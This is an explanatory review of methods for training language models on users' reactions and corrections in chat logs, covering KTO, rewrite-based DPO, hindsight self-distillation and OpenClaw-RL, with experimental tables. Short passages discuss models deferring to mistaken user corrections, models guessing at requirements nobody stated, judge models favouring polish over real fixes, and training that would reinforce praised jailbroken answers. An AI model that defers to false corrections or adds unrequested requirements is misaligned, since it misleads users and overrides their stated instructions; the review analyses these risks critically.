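The method works without giving the labelling model the correct shapes, because it is easier to recognise "try again" as a complaint than to recognise a bat in a tangram. Human annotators showed the same difference, with all three agreeing 93% of the time on whether a player was satisfied but only 65% on which selection she had asked for.

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
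|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 31.4% | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Average turns per game | 8.87 | 8.16 | 7.33 | 6.99 | 6.92 | 6.87 | 6.71 |

When the researchers brought the starting model back for the sixth round, it won 33.0% of its games, so players getting better with practice doesn't explain the improvement. The gains in the first three rounds are far too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 77.3% to 81.9% could be. Pairs of people won all 50 of their games.

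Chen and colleagues also tried using the negative labels. After three rounds, a version that scored positive labels as +1 and negative ones as −0.1 had reached 70.7%, compared with 78.7% for the version that ignored negatives. Ten shapes allow 1,024 selections, so a negative label rules out one and leaves 1,023. A chatbot has vastly more possible answers, so a bare "that's wrong" narrows them down even less. Negative examples can sometimes help, though. Kojima and colleagues' system completed slightly fewer tasks without them.

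Players' reactions in this game are more reliable than users' reactions in ordinary chats. The player knows which shapes are right, and the screen marks a wrong selection in red, so she is unlikely to overlook a mistake or to object because of a false belief. When she moves on, she has usually got what she wanted, whereas a chatbot user may have given up. The results show that a model can learn quickly from well-informed reactions on a narrow task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models probably lost some of their other abilities.

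### Learning from unpaired praise and complaints

Training on preference pairs requires two answers to the same request. Chat logs mostly contain one answer and one reaction, so developers need a method that can learn from a praised answer to one request and a criticised answer to another. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this. It starts from how much training has changed an answer's probability:

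*r* = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before it. The training then tries to make the following value as large as possible, averaged over all the examples:

- for a good answer, λgood · σ(β(*r* − *z*))
- for a bad answer, λbad · σ(β(*z* − *r*))

Here σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*u*), which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The baseline *z* is the average of *r* over the answers the model would now write, so a good answer has to gain more than the model's answers have gained on average. β sets how quickly the value flattens. The two λs let the developer give more weight to the rarer kind of example, which in chat logs is praise.

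The flattening keeps bad answers from dominating the training. With β at 1 and *z* at 0, once a bad answer has become 20 times less likely, its *r* is about −3, and training pushes its probability down less than a fifth as hard as at the start.

KTO did poorly in Chen and colleagues' game. With positive and negative labels, it reached 52.0% after two rounds and fell to 46.9% after three, and at one point the model began issuing meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". A version that discarded neutral messages reached 66.1%. These results are weak evidence against KTO in general, because the researchers retrained the other models from the start each round but kept fine-tuning the KTO models from one round to the next. They suspect this caused the trouble.

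KTO also can't correct for biased verdicts. Its formula uses only the label and the probabilities, so it would raise the probability of the jailbroken answers that LMSYS users praised.

### Choosing what counts as success

Labels depend on what the developer decides to count. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. An algorithm chose among six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. It tallied each style's successes and failures and mostly chose styles that had done well, while sometimes trying the others in case they were better.

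The researchers ran the algorithm separately with three definitions of success, for about 480 conversations each: the visitor rated the conversation at least 6 out of 7, the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye, or the visitor spoke at least twice.

Concise answers at normal speed did best on ratings, with a 63.3% success rate, and on polite endings, with 39.2%. Fast, detailed speech did best on turns, with 59.8%, although slow, concise speech was almost level. On polite endings, however, fast, detailed speech failed in all eight of its conversations. The sample is small because the algorithm soon stopped choosing that style, but the contrast suggests that a robot can learn quite different habits from different signs of success.

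None of the three definitions counted corrections, so the study can't show what the robot would have learned from them. The turn count also rewards some misunderstandings, because a visitor who asks for the toilets, can't follow the answer and asks again has spoken twice. A developer who rewards a chatbot for longer conversations makes the same mistake if some of the extra messages are corrections.

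### Turning corrections into better answers

A verdict discards most of what a user writes. "No, I wanted a speech, not part of her paper" becomes a single negative label, although it says what the answer should have been. To use that information, a developer can have a model rewrite the answer:

1. She finds a request *x*, an old answer *y*old and a complaint about it.
2. She gives all three to a model, which may be stronger than the one that wrote the old answer, and asks it for a better answer, *y*new.
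3. She trains the assistant to give *y*new in response to *x*.

For the last step she can use supervised fine-tuning. She can also pair the two answers and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO minimises

−log σ(β[*r*new − *r*old]),

where *r* and σ mean the same as in KTO. The loss falls as the new answer gains probability relative to the old one. Pairing shows the model what to avoid as well as what to write, but the two answers will differ in more than the point that the user complained about. If the rewriting model tends to write longer answers, DPO will also teach the assistant to write longer answers.

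During training, the assistant usually gets the request without the complaint, because the next user who makes the request won't have complained yet. This works when the complaint corrects an error, such as a wrong cooking time, but not when it adds a requirement, such as a party of forty. The developer should therefore first filter out complaints that apply only to one user.

*WildFeedback* (2024) aims to align language models with the feedback users give during conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which draws on users' feedback in their own words and on their long-term conversation histories. The paper reports that RLHI clearly improved on strong baselines in results for individual users, and that users' feedback helped with reasoning and other tasks.

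Results for individual users can look better than results for everyone, because a correction may be right for the person who made it but mislead the assistant about other people. For example, a vegan user's complaint about cheese is a good guide to what she will want next week. RLHI's gains therefore don't show that a developer could improve a general assistant by the same amount. The experiments also used a fixed set of training data. The researchers expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they have not yet tested this.

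### Rewrites compared with fresh answers

A stronger model can often improve on a weak answer without knowing what the user objected to, so Liu and colleagues tested whether seeing the complaint helps. They took 1,000 answers from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat, all of which had drawn complaints from users. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a fresh answer from the request alone and a rewrite from the request, the old answer and the complaint.

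A reward model then compared the answers in pairs, once with the complaint added to the request and once with the request alone.

| | LMSYS, scored with the complaint | LMSYS, scored without it | WildChat, scored with the complaint | WildChat, scored without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite beats old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Rewrite beats fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

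The rewrites might still have satisfied the users who complained, even though they scored low when the scorer didn't see the complaint. A scorer that sees only a request for a pasta recipe has no basis for rating a vegan one higher. But the assistant also sees only the request during training. Many of the rewrites probably made sense as replies to the complaint but were strange replies to the original request, which is a good reason to be careful about training on them.

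The 48% is more surprising, because the scorer had the complaint and GPT-4o-mini had written the fresh answer without it. This may be partly because the rewrite started from the old answer, which in LMSYS usually came from a much weaker model. The rewrite may have kept some of that answer's structure and mistakes. Liu and colleagues introduced the complaint and the old answer together, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of the complaint from the harm of starting with a poor draft.

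They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
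| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS** | | | | |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| Rewrites using the complaints | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| **WildChat** | | | | |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
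| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on rewrites gave higher scores than training on fresh answers to the same requests in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, but lower scores in all four on WildBench. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after training on rewrites than it did with no further training. Mistral still improved a great deal, because the answers it trained on came from a much better model. Its MT-Bench score nearly doubled when it trained on fresh answers to random requests, with no feedback involved. By comparison, using the content of the complaints added at most 0.55 points on MT-Bench and lowered WildBench scores by up to 20 points.

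Complaints weren't much use for choosing training requests either. Training on fresh answers to requests where users had complained about an earlier model's answer did better than training on fresh answers to random requests in only two of the four MT-Bench comparisons (Liu and colleagues say three) and in none on WildBench. KTO did worse than training on fresh answers in every comparison, though it was at a disadvantage because it learned only from the older models' answers, while the other methods had GPT-4o-mini's.

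Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference between the benchmarks. WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and training on rewrites may have taught the models to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions. They didn't check this directly, but counting how often the trained models add requirements that nobody asked for would be one way to test it.

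### Whether the judges are at fault

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' complaints are more useful than these results suggest, and that automatic judges don't detect the benefit. Their evidence comes from the 2026 experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revised answers with and without the user's complaint. Both revisions started from the old answer, so this comparison isolates the effect of the complaint, unlike Liu and colleagues' comparison.

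Both models resolved more of the issues real users had raised when the models were shown the complaint, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that also saw the complaint. When the same judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it preferred the one written without it, by 55.4% to 32.5% for the weaker Gemini model and 51.8% to 35.0% for Qwen. It rated the rest as ties.

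If both revisions fix the problem, a judge may have good reason to prefer the uninformed one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore selected the cases where, according to the first check, only the informed revision had fixed it, both for the real complaints and for the errors they had planted.

| | Number of cases | Judge chose the revision that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, Gemini's revisions | 215 | 34.0% |
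| Real complaints, Qwen's revisions | 274 | 54.0% |
| Planted errors, Gemini's revisions | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen's revisions | 574 | 80.8% |

They propose that a model is bad at judging corrections it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions where only the informed revision had removed a planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% on questions where it had needed the feedback. If this holds generally, a developer who uses a model to grade answers will undervalue the corrections that the model has most to learn from.

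Judges also seem to reward general polish, even over fixing the actual mistake. When Gemini's uninformed revisions left the planted error in place, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini revise them again. The judge preferred a second revision made with the feedback to the first revision, by 51.0% to 37.6%. But it preferred a second revision made without feedback to one made with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%.

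The planted errors are the best evidence for this argument. The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, and their automatic check of whether a revision had fixed it agreed well with human annotators. In 39.0% of the 205 cases with Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the version that still contained the error. These cases were unusually hard because Gemini 3 Flash had failed to find the errors unaided and the judge was from the same model family. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the judge chose correctly 95.2% of the time.

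The results on real complaints are much less certain. The check agreed only weakly with people on these complaints, and its errors are more common among cases selected because it gave the two revisions different verdicts. In an invented example, both revisions fix the problem in 800 of 1,000 cases, only the informed revision fixes it in 100, and neither fixes it in 100. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, the check would pick out 162 cases in which only the informed revision seemed to work, and it would be right about 81 of them.

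Random errors can't account for the 34%, however. If the judge chose well in the genuine cases and had no preference in the others, it should have picked the informed revision more than half the time. The judge favored something about the uninformed revisions, possibly their polish. But the informed revisions may also have been worse in other ways. The annotators said they couldn't guarantee that the revisions were free of new mistakes.

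The check also favours the informed revision, because it tests whether the answer deals with the complaint, and only one of the revising models saw the complaint. If a user objects that a summary leaves out the costs, the informed revision will include them, and the other will do so only by luck. This shows that the model followed the feedback, but not that the answer is better for other people who make the same request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to keep only complaints that would apply to everyone, which helps, but some of the judge's supposed errors may still be reasonable choices, given that it didn't know what the user wanted.

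The prompt for revising answers may have made the informed revisions worse. Its instructions limited the model to information available when the user first asked. The model can't follow that rule and also act on a complaint that adds a new requirement.

Even if the judges are biased as Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, the bias would explain only part of what Liu and colleagues found. It fits the comparisons in which the scorer was given only the request, but it doesn't explain why rewrites won only 48% of comparisons in LMSYS and 44% in WildChat when the scorer was also given the complaint. That scorer was a different kind of model and may have been poor at using the complaint, but nobody has shown this.

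It also doesn't readily explain the WildBench scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, although they expect their findings to carry over. After training, the judge compares answers to new questions, which involve no complaint hidden from the judge. A general bias toward polished answers could still distort the scores, but GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions, and rewrites mostly did better than fresh answers on MT-Bench. Judge bias would have to be much stronger on long questions than on short ones to produce this pattern. It might be, since a judge can more easily miss a detail in a long answer.

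### An experiment that would decide

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train models on rewrites and test them without relying on a language model's preferences. They could start with complaints that someone has checked against an outside source, such as a test or a reference work, and that would apply to anyone with the same request. One model would then prepare three sets of training answers to those requests:

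- revisions of the old answer, made with the complaint
- revisions of the old answer, made without it
- fresh answers, made from the request alone

The researchers would match the three sets for length and train several copies of the same model on each. They would evaluate the copies on new programming tasks with automatic tests and on questions with known answers. For other kinds of request, people would need to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that annotators had great difficulty with such comparisons because the answers were long and covered unfamiliar subjects. The best judges would therefore probably be people reading answers to their own requests.

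If models trained on informed revisions solved more tasks than those trained on uninformed ones, the complaints would have been useful for training, regardless of what automatic judges prefer. If the two groups did equally well but models trained on fresh answers did better, the old drafts would explain Liu and colleagues' results. The researchers should also report results separately for complete and incomplete requests. If informed revisions improved performance only on incomplete requests and reduced it on complete ones, that would support the idea that this training encourages guessing.

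The test would need nearly 1,500 tasks for each kind of training to detect a rise in the success rate from 60% to 65%, according to the formula used above for correction rates. The researchers could use fewer if they gave every model the same tasks and compared the results task by task.

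## Training on the wording of a correction

When developers train a model on rewritten answers, they also train it on any changes the rewriting model made beyond the user's correction. They can avoid this by keeping the old answer and having the model reassess each word of it in light of the user's reply. How much the model can learn this way depends on what the user wrote. "That's wrong" contains only an evaluative signal, about how good the answer was, while "No, I wanted a speech" also contains a directive signal, about how the answer should change.

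Directive signals are useful because models fix more errors when feedback is more specific. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the simulated user revealed in their experiments with planted errors. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what was wrong, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash also improved with more specific feedback, but by less, fixing 89.7% when told only that something was wrong and 92.8% when told what was wrong. Training has to produce the same improvement before the user gives any feedback.

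### Scoring the old answer again

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this by self-distillation, which trains a model towards its own output under extra context. Their method has four steps:

1. The model reads the conversation so far, *x*, and writes an answer, *y*.
2. The user replies with a message, *o*.
3. The same model reads *x* again, this time with *o* attached and an instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide. It doesn't write anything. It only calculates how probable each token of the old answer would now be.
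4. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose in step 3, and less likely if it fell.

The model in step 3 is called the hindsight policy. If *x*ᵢ stands for the conversation plus the part of the answer before token *i*, the advantage of that token is

*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *o*) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)].

In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

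| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability with the reply in view | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model continued instead of stopping. The later words are likely once the comma is there, so the reply hardly changes their probabilities. A method that labelled the whole answer as bad would have penalised "YES" as well.

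At each token, the hindsight policy sees only the part of the old answer that comes before it. This is enough for a correction such as "I said YES or NO only", but "shorter, please" is harder to use when the answer's full length isn't available.

### Two descriptions of the same update

The update can also be described as distillation, with the hindsight policy as the teacher and the ordinary model as the student. Training then minimises

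*L* = Σᵢ KL(π(· | *x*ᵢ) ‖ π(· | *x*ᵢ, *o*)),

where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the sum of *p*(*v*) log[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)] over every possible next token *v*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The teacher stays fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse.

This loss compares the two distributions over all possible tokens, whereas the advantage concerns only the token in the answer. Both lead to the same update on average, because the gradient of the KL term is the advantage's update averaged over the tokens the model might draw, with the sign reversed because training reduces a loss.

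Suppose that after "YES" the model can only write a comma (probability 0.60) or stop (0.40), and that with the reply in its context these probabilities become 0.05 and 0.95. The advantage is then log(0.05/0.60) = −2.48 for the comma and log(0.95/0.40) = 0.86 for stopping. When the model draws the comma, the negative advantage lowers the comma's score, before conversion to a probability, by 0.40 × 2.48 = 0.99. When it stops, the positive advantage makes stopping more likely and lowers the comma's score by 0.60 × 0.86 = 0.52. The average is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.80, which is the slope of the KL term. Using one drawn token takes less computation but makes each update noisier.

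The argument holds only if the model being trained generates the tokens itself. In the main experiments, however, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained other models on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. They acknowledge that this biases the method, but say that their one-token estimate is still correct on average for a modified loss. That is true if the model samples a new token at each point in the logged answer, but if training uses the logged tokens themselves, the estimate is biased for the modified loss too.

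### Results from real conversations

The researchers started from WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 of them had no user reply, and the remaining 14,000 provided about 50,000 sets of context, answer and reply. The researchers trained four models on these and tested each one before and after:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, maths and code | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
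|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned on examples | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

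Most scores rose slightly. The largest gain, 8.2 points, was for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, but the same model got worse at maths and code. The researchers had also used this model to choose the learning rate, which may account for some of its gain. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use GPT models as judges, which have the biases described earlier. IFEval is better evidence because it checks automatically whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. But it has only 541 requests, so the gain of 1.1 points for Qwen3-8B amounts to about six more correct answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

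Imitating the logged answers can't explain the gains. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. This is to be expected, since many of the answers came from weaker models and had drawn complaints. A further control would pair each answer with a user's reply from a different conversation. If the scores rose just as much, the improvement would have little to do with what users said.

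The selection of conversations mattered. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat:

| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, maths and code | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Conversations with feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

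Training on random conversations did little harm or good, perhaps partly because the method mostly ignores replies unrelated to the answer. In the researchers' examples, when a user follows a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages are close to zero throughout. When the user instead asks for the draft in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Just" get large negative advantages. This is useful if the user always writes formally at work, but if they only wanted a second version to compare, the training penalises a draft that met their request.

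### Fitting a model to one user

The same method can change a model's weights to suit one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a user who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's replies and later chose between the trained model's summaries and the original model's. The trained model won more than 85% of these comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model did when the original's prompt included the user's preferences.

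After 250 interactions, the researchers switched the user's preference to detailed, professional text, and the model soon reversed its style. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B was given three compatible preferences in turn, for 500 interactions each, and kept following the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user in this test because smaller models had become too unreliable.

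In both tests, the model that played the user also judged the results, using the same description of the user's taste. It was told to judge only style and ignore factual accuracy. The results therefore show that a model can quickly pick up a clear and consistent style, but not whether its answers become less accurate as it does so. Real users also complain less regularly than the simulated user, which responded to every answer.

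Changing a model's weights to fit one user's preference is justified only if it is more useful than writing the preference down. A separate copy of a model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, whereas a note saying "prefers short, casual answers" takes one line. The user can also read and delete the note. Private facts may end up in the weights, where they are harder to remove. However, changing the weights avoids adding the note to every request, and it might capture tastes that the user couldn't put into words.

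### The claim about hidden rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that their method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much she really values an answer. They call its assumptions idealised:

- The user chooses her reply with a probability proportional to *p*(*o* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)). The first factor is how common the reply is in general, and *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) is the reward it brings her after answer *y*.
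- The reward of an answer, *r*(*x*, *y*), is the average of *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) over the replies she might send.
- The hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule exactly, so π(*y* | *x*, *o*) is proportional to π(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*o* | *x*, *y*).

The average advantage of a whole answer is then

*r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*),

where *Z* is the average of exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)) over replies in general. If *Z* were the same for every answer, a higher advantage would mean a higher reward. But *Z* depends on the answer, and it can cancel the reward completely.

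For example, suppose users thank the assistant half the time overall and object the other half. After a good answer, thanking has a reward of 2 and objecting 0. After a bad one, thanking has a reward of −3 and objecting −1. The user then thanks the assistant for 88% of good answers and objects to 88% of bad ones. The average reward is 1.76 for the good answer and −1.24 for the bad one. But log *Z* is 1.43 for the good answer and −1.57 for the bad one, so both have an average advantage of 0.33, and the method would not favor the good answer. The argument therefore works only under the further assumption that *Z* doesn't vary between answers.

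The third assumption also conflicts with how the method works in practice. A perfect Bayesian who read "I said YES or NO only" would infer that the previous answer was probably too long, and would assign a higher probability to the long answer. The real model assigns a lower probability to that answer because it is instructed to treat the message as guidance. The benchmark results don't depend on the derivation, but it isn't a good reason to expect the method to work elsewhere.

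### Votes and hints

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave the model to work out what the user's message means. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge for this. The system trains, during use, the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Judging and training run separately from the part that answers users, so users don't have to wait for them.

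After each turn, the judge looks at what came next, which may be a user's message or the output of a program the assistant ran. It then produces up to two things:

- **A vote.** The judge gives the answer +1, −1 or 0, and can vote several times and take the majority. This is the evaluative signal.
- **A hint.** If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge restates it as an instruction of one to three sentences. This is the directive signal. "Thanks, looks good" leads to a vote but no hint.

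The system adds the hint to the original request, and the same model, now acting as teacher, re-scores the old answer. The loss for each token combines both signals:

*L* = *w*vote × *L*vote + *w*hint × *L*hint,

with both weights set to 1. The vote applies equally to every token in the answer, while the hint can raise some tokens and lower others. If there is no hint, the second term is zero.

A poor hint can make the teacher favour words that the student would almost never write, which makes training unstable. The judge therefore writes three candidate hints. For each hint, the system counts how many of the student's four most likely next tokens are also among the teacher's four most likely at each point in the answer. It picks the hint with the highest total.

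In the Patel example, suppose the student's most likely opening words are "Dr", "Professor", "This" and "The". With the hint "write what a host would say aloud", the teacher's might be "Good", "Dr", "Please" and "Professor", an overlap of two. With "write a toast", they might be "Ladies", "Friends", "Good" and "Dr", an overlap of one, so the first hint scores higher at this position. The rule's weakness is that a hint that changed nothing would have a perfect overlap, so it relies on the judge to write hints only when they would be useful.

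The system also limits a hint's effect on any token by clipping the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities to the range from −*C* to *C*, with *C* set to 1 for personal assistants. The comma's −2.48 would become −1. The system then multiplies the result by the student's probability for the token, divided by the total probability of the student's four most likely tokens. If the comma and stopping were the only two candidates, the comma would get −1 × 0.60 = −0.60 and stopping would get 0.86 × 0.40 = +0.35. The system therefore adjusts the probabilities of several possible next tokens at once, including ones the model didn't write.

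### Tests with a simulated student, assistant and teacher

Wang and colleagues tested the system on school maths problems, with three users played by Qwen3-32B. The student wanted solutions without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. The teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases like "well done!". None of them mentioned their preference in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took until the model's first answer met the preference three times in a row.

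| Method | Average sessions needed when the three users shared a model | Average sessions needed when each had a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were the slowest method, probably in part because only some replies contain a usable correction, but they helped when added to the votes. Changing the weights was faster than keeping notes in a memory system only when the three users shared a model, not when each had a separate one.

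Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared model did better because the three users' goals were related. A simpler explanation is that it had more data, since the system updates the model after every 16 training samples and three users produce these about three times as fast as one. The shared test also avoided real conflicts, because the users gave the model different jobs and the opening message showed which style to use. If two users made the same request but wanted different things, as might happen with the introduction for Dr Patel, the opening message would not show which style each user wanted.

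The preferences were also easy to meet superficially. In one published example, the comment "Correct answer: 189 hours" became five paragraphs of praise with emojis. A real teacher might have preferred something in between. The student in the published prompt also wants the method explained and won't hide that she had help, which doesn't match the paper's main description of her.

Comparisons between versions of the system help show which parts matter:

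- **Choice of hint.** With the larger Qwen3-32B as the assistant, the system needed 12.5 sessions when it chose one hint for the whole answer by overlap, and 12.4 when it could choose a different hint at each token. With a randomly chosen hint it needed 16.1, which was no better than votes alone (15.8).
- **Number of tokens compared.** The smaller assistant, Qwen3-4B, needed 20.2 sessions when the system compared the two likeliest tokens at each position, 10.3 with four, and 9.8 with twenty. When the system used only the token that the model had written, it needed 31.0.
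- **Clipping.** In separate training on maths problems with a calculation tool, the model's answers kept getting longer. By the end, half of them ran into the length limit without clipping, compared with a fifth with clipping.
- **Size of the judge.** A larger judge made almost no difference (12.3 sessions compared with 12.5). The figures for the smaller judge are identical to those reported elsewhere for the 32B assistant, however, so one of the tables may be mislabelled.

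The 31.0 figure is relevant to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method because that method also adjusts only one token at each position. Single-token updates are noisy, and 16 samples don't average out much of the noise. The noise should matter less over 50,000 interactions.

### The two methods compared

Nobody has tested the two complete methods on the same conversations, but their designs involve different trade-offs:

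| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information from each turn | A separate advantage for each token, from the user's own words | A vote on the whole answer and, if there is a hint, advantages for four tokens at each position |
| Stability | Irrelevant replies have little effect, but the basic formula doesn't limit the advantages | Clipping and the choice of hint limit sudden changes |
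| Cost | One extra scoring of each answer, which can be done on old logs | A judge for every turn, several hints to write and score, and eight GPUs in the personal tests |
| A mistaken correction | The penalty depends on how far the model accepts the correction | The vote can penalise the whole answer, and the hint can repeat the mistake |

Writing a hint may be worth the extra effort. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that feedback is useful only if it is informative and the model can interpret it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training got worse when the model had one attempt to learn from and the teacher saw only the raw feedback. Adding an explanation of what had gone wrong reduced the number of tasks on which the model always failed. The same problem could arise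 with chat logs, which usually contain one answer to each request.

Feedback also seems to work better when it points to a specific part of the answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, had a second model criticise each step of a solution. Training on these criticisms gave scores 16.11 points higher than training on right-or-wrong rewards, and 5.27 points higher than self-distillation with the correct solution. The criticisms mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning failed. Similarly, *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports that a scoring teacher moved probability towards self-correction when told what was wrong, but not when shown only the right solution.

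These studies used reasoning problems and feedback from models or automatic checks. Users seldom comment on an answer step by step, though tools such as FeedbackGPT make this easier. In a small pilot described in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), even models trained on verified corrections didn't reliably recover from their own errors, though they got better at predicting such corrections. The models already answered 86% to 92% of the test questions correctly, so they had little room to improve.

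### When the correction is wrong

With Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, a mistaken user has the most influence over a model that defers easily. Suppose a model gives the word "eggs" a probability of 0.80 when writing a carbonara recipe, and the user then insists on cream. If the model doesn't defer, the user's objection might lower that probability to 0.72, for an advantage of −0.11. If it does defer, the probability might fall to 0.10, for an advantage of −2.08, about twenty times as large. Training then makes the model that deferred more likely to leave out the eggs for people who never mentioned cream.

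The method may also encourage the model to defer to users even when they are wrong. The hindsight prompt tells it to use the user's message as a guide, and it has to score the old answer without first writing out any reasoning. The gains Lee measured after a challenge depended on the model having room to reason. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the hindsight prompt include principles for interpreting feedback. A developer could, for instance, tell the model to disregard corrections it has good reason to think are false.

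OpenClaw-RL uses a separate judge that could reject a false correction, but the judge's published instructions make this unlikely. It must count every request for a change as negative feedback and never as a new instruction. Its prompts for personal assistants also contain only the assistant's answer and what came next, not the user's request, so it can't check whether the assistant misread the request or the user changed her mind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections could damage the model and call for better filtering.

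Answers that were already right may need different treatment. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that self-distillation on correct answers can make training collapse. Its method therefore reinforces correct answers directly and uses feedback only on incorrect ones. A developer could do the same with user corrections when she can check the answers against a test or a reference work.

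### Evidence from real users

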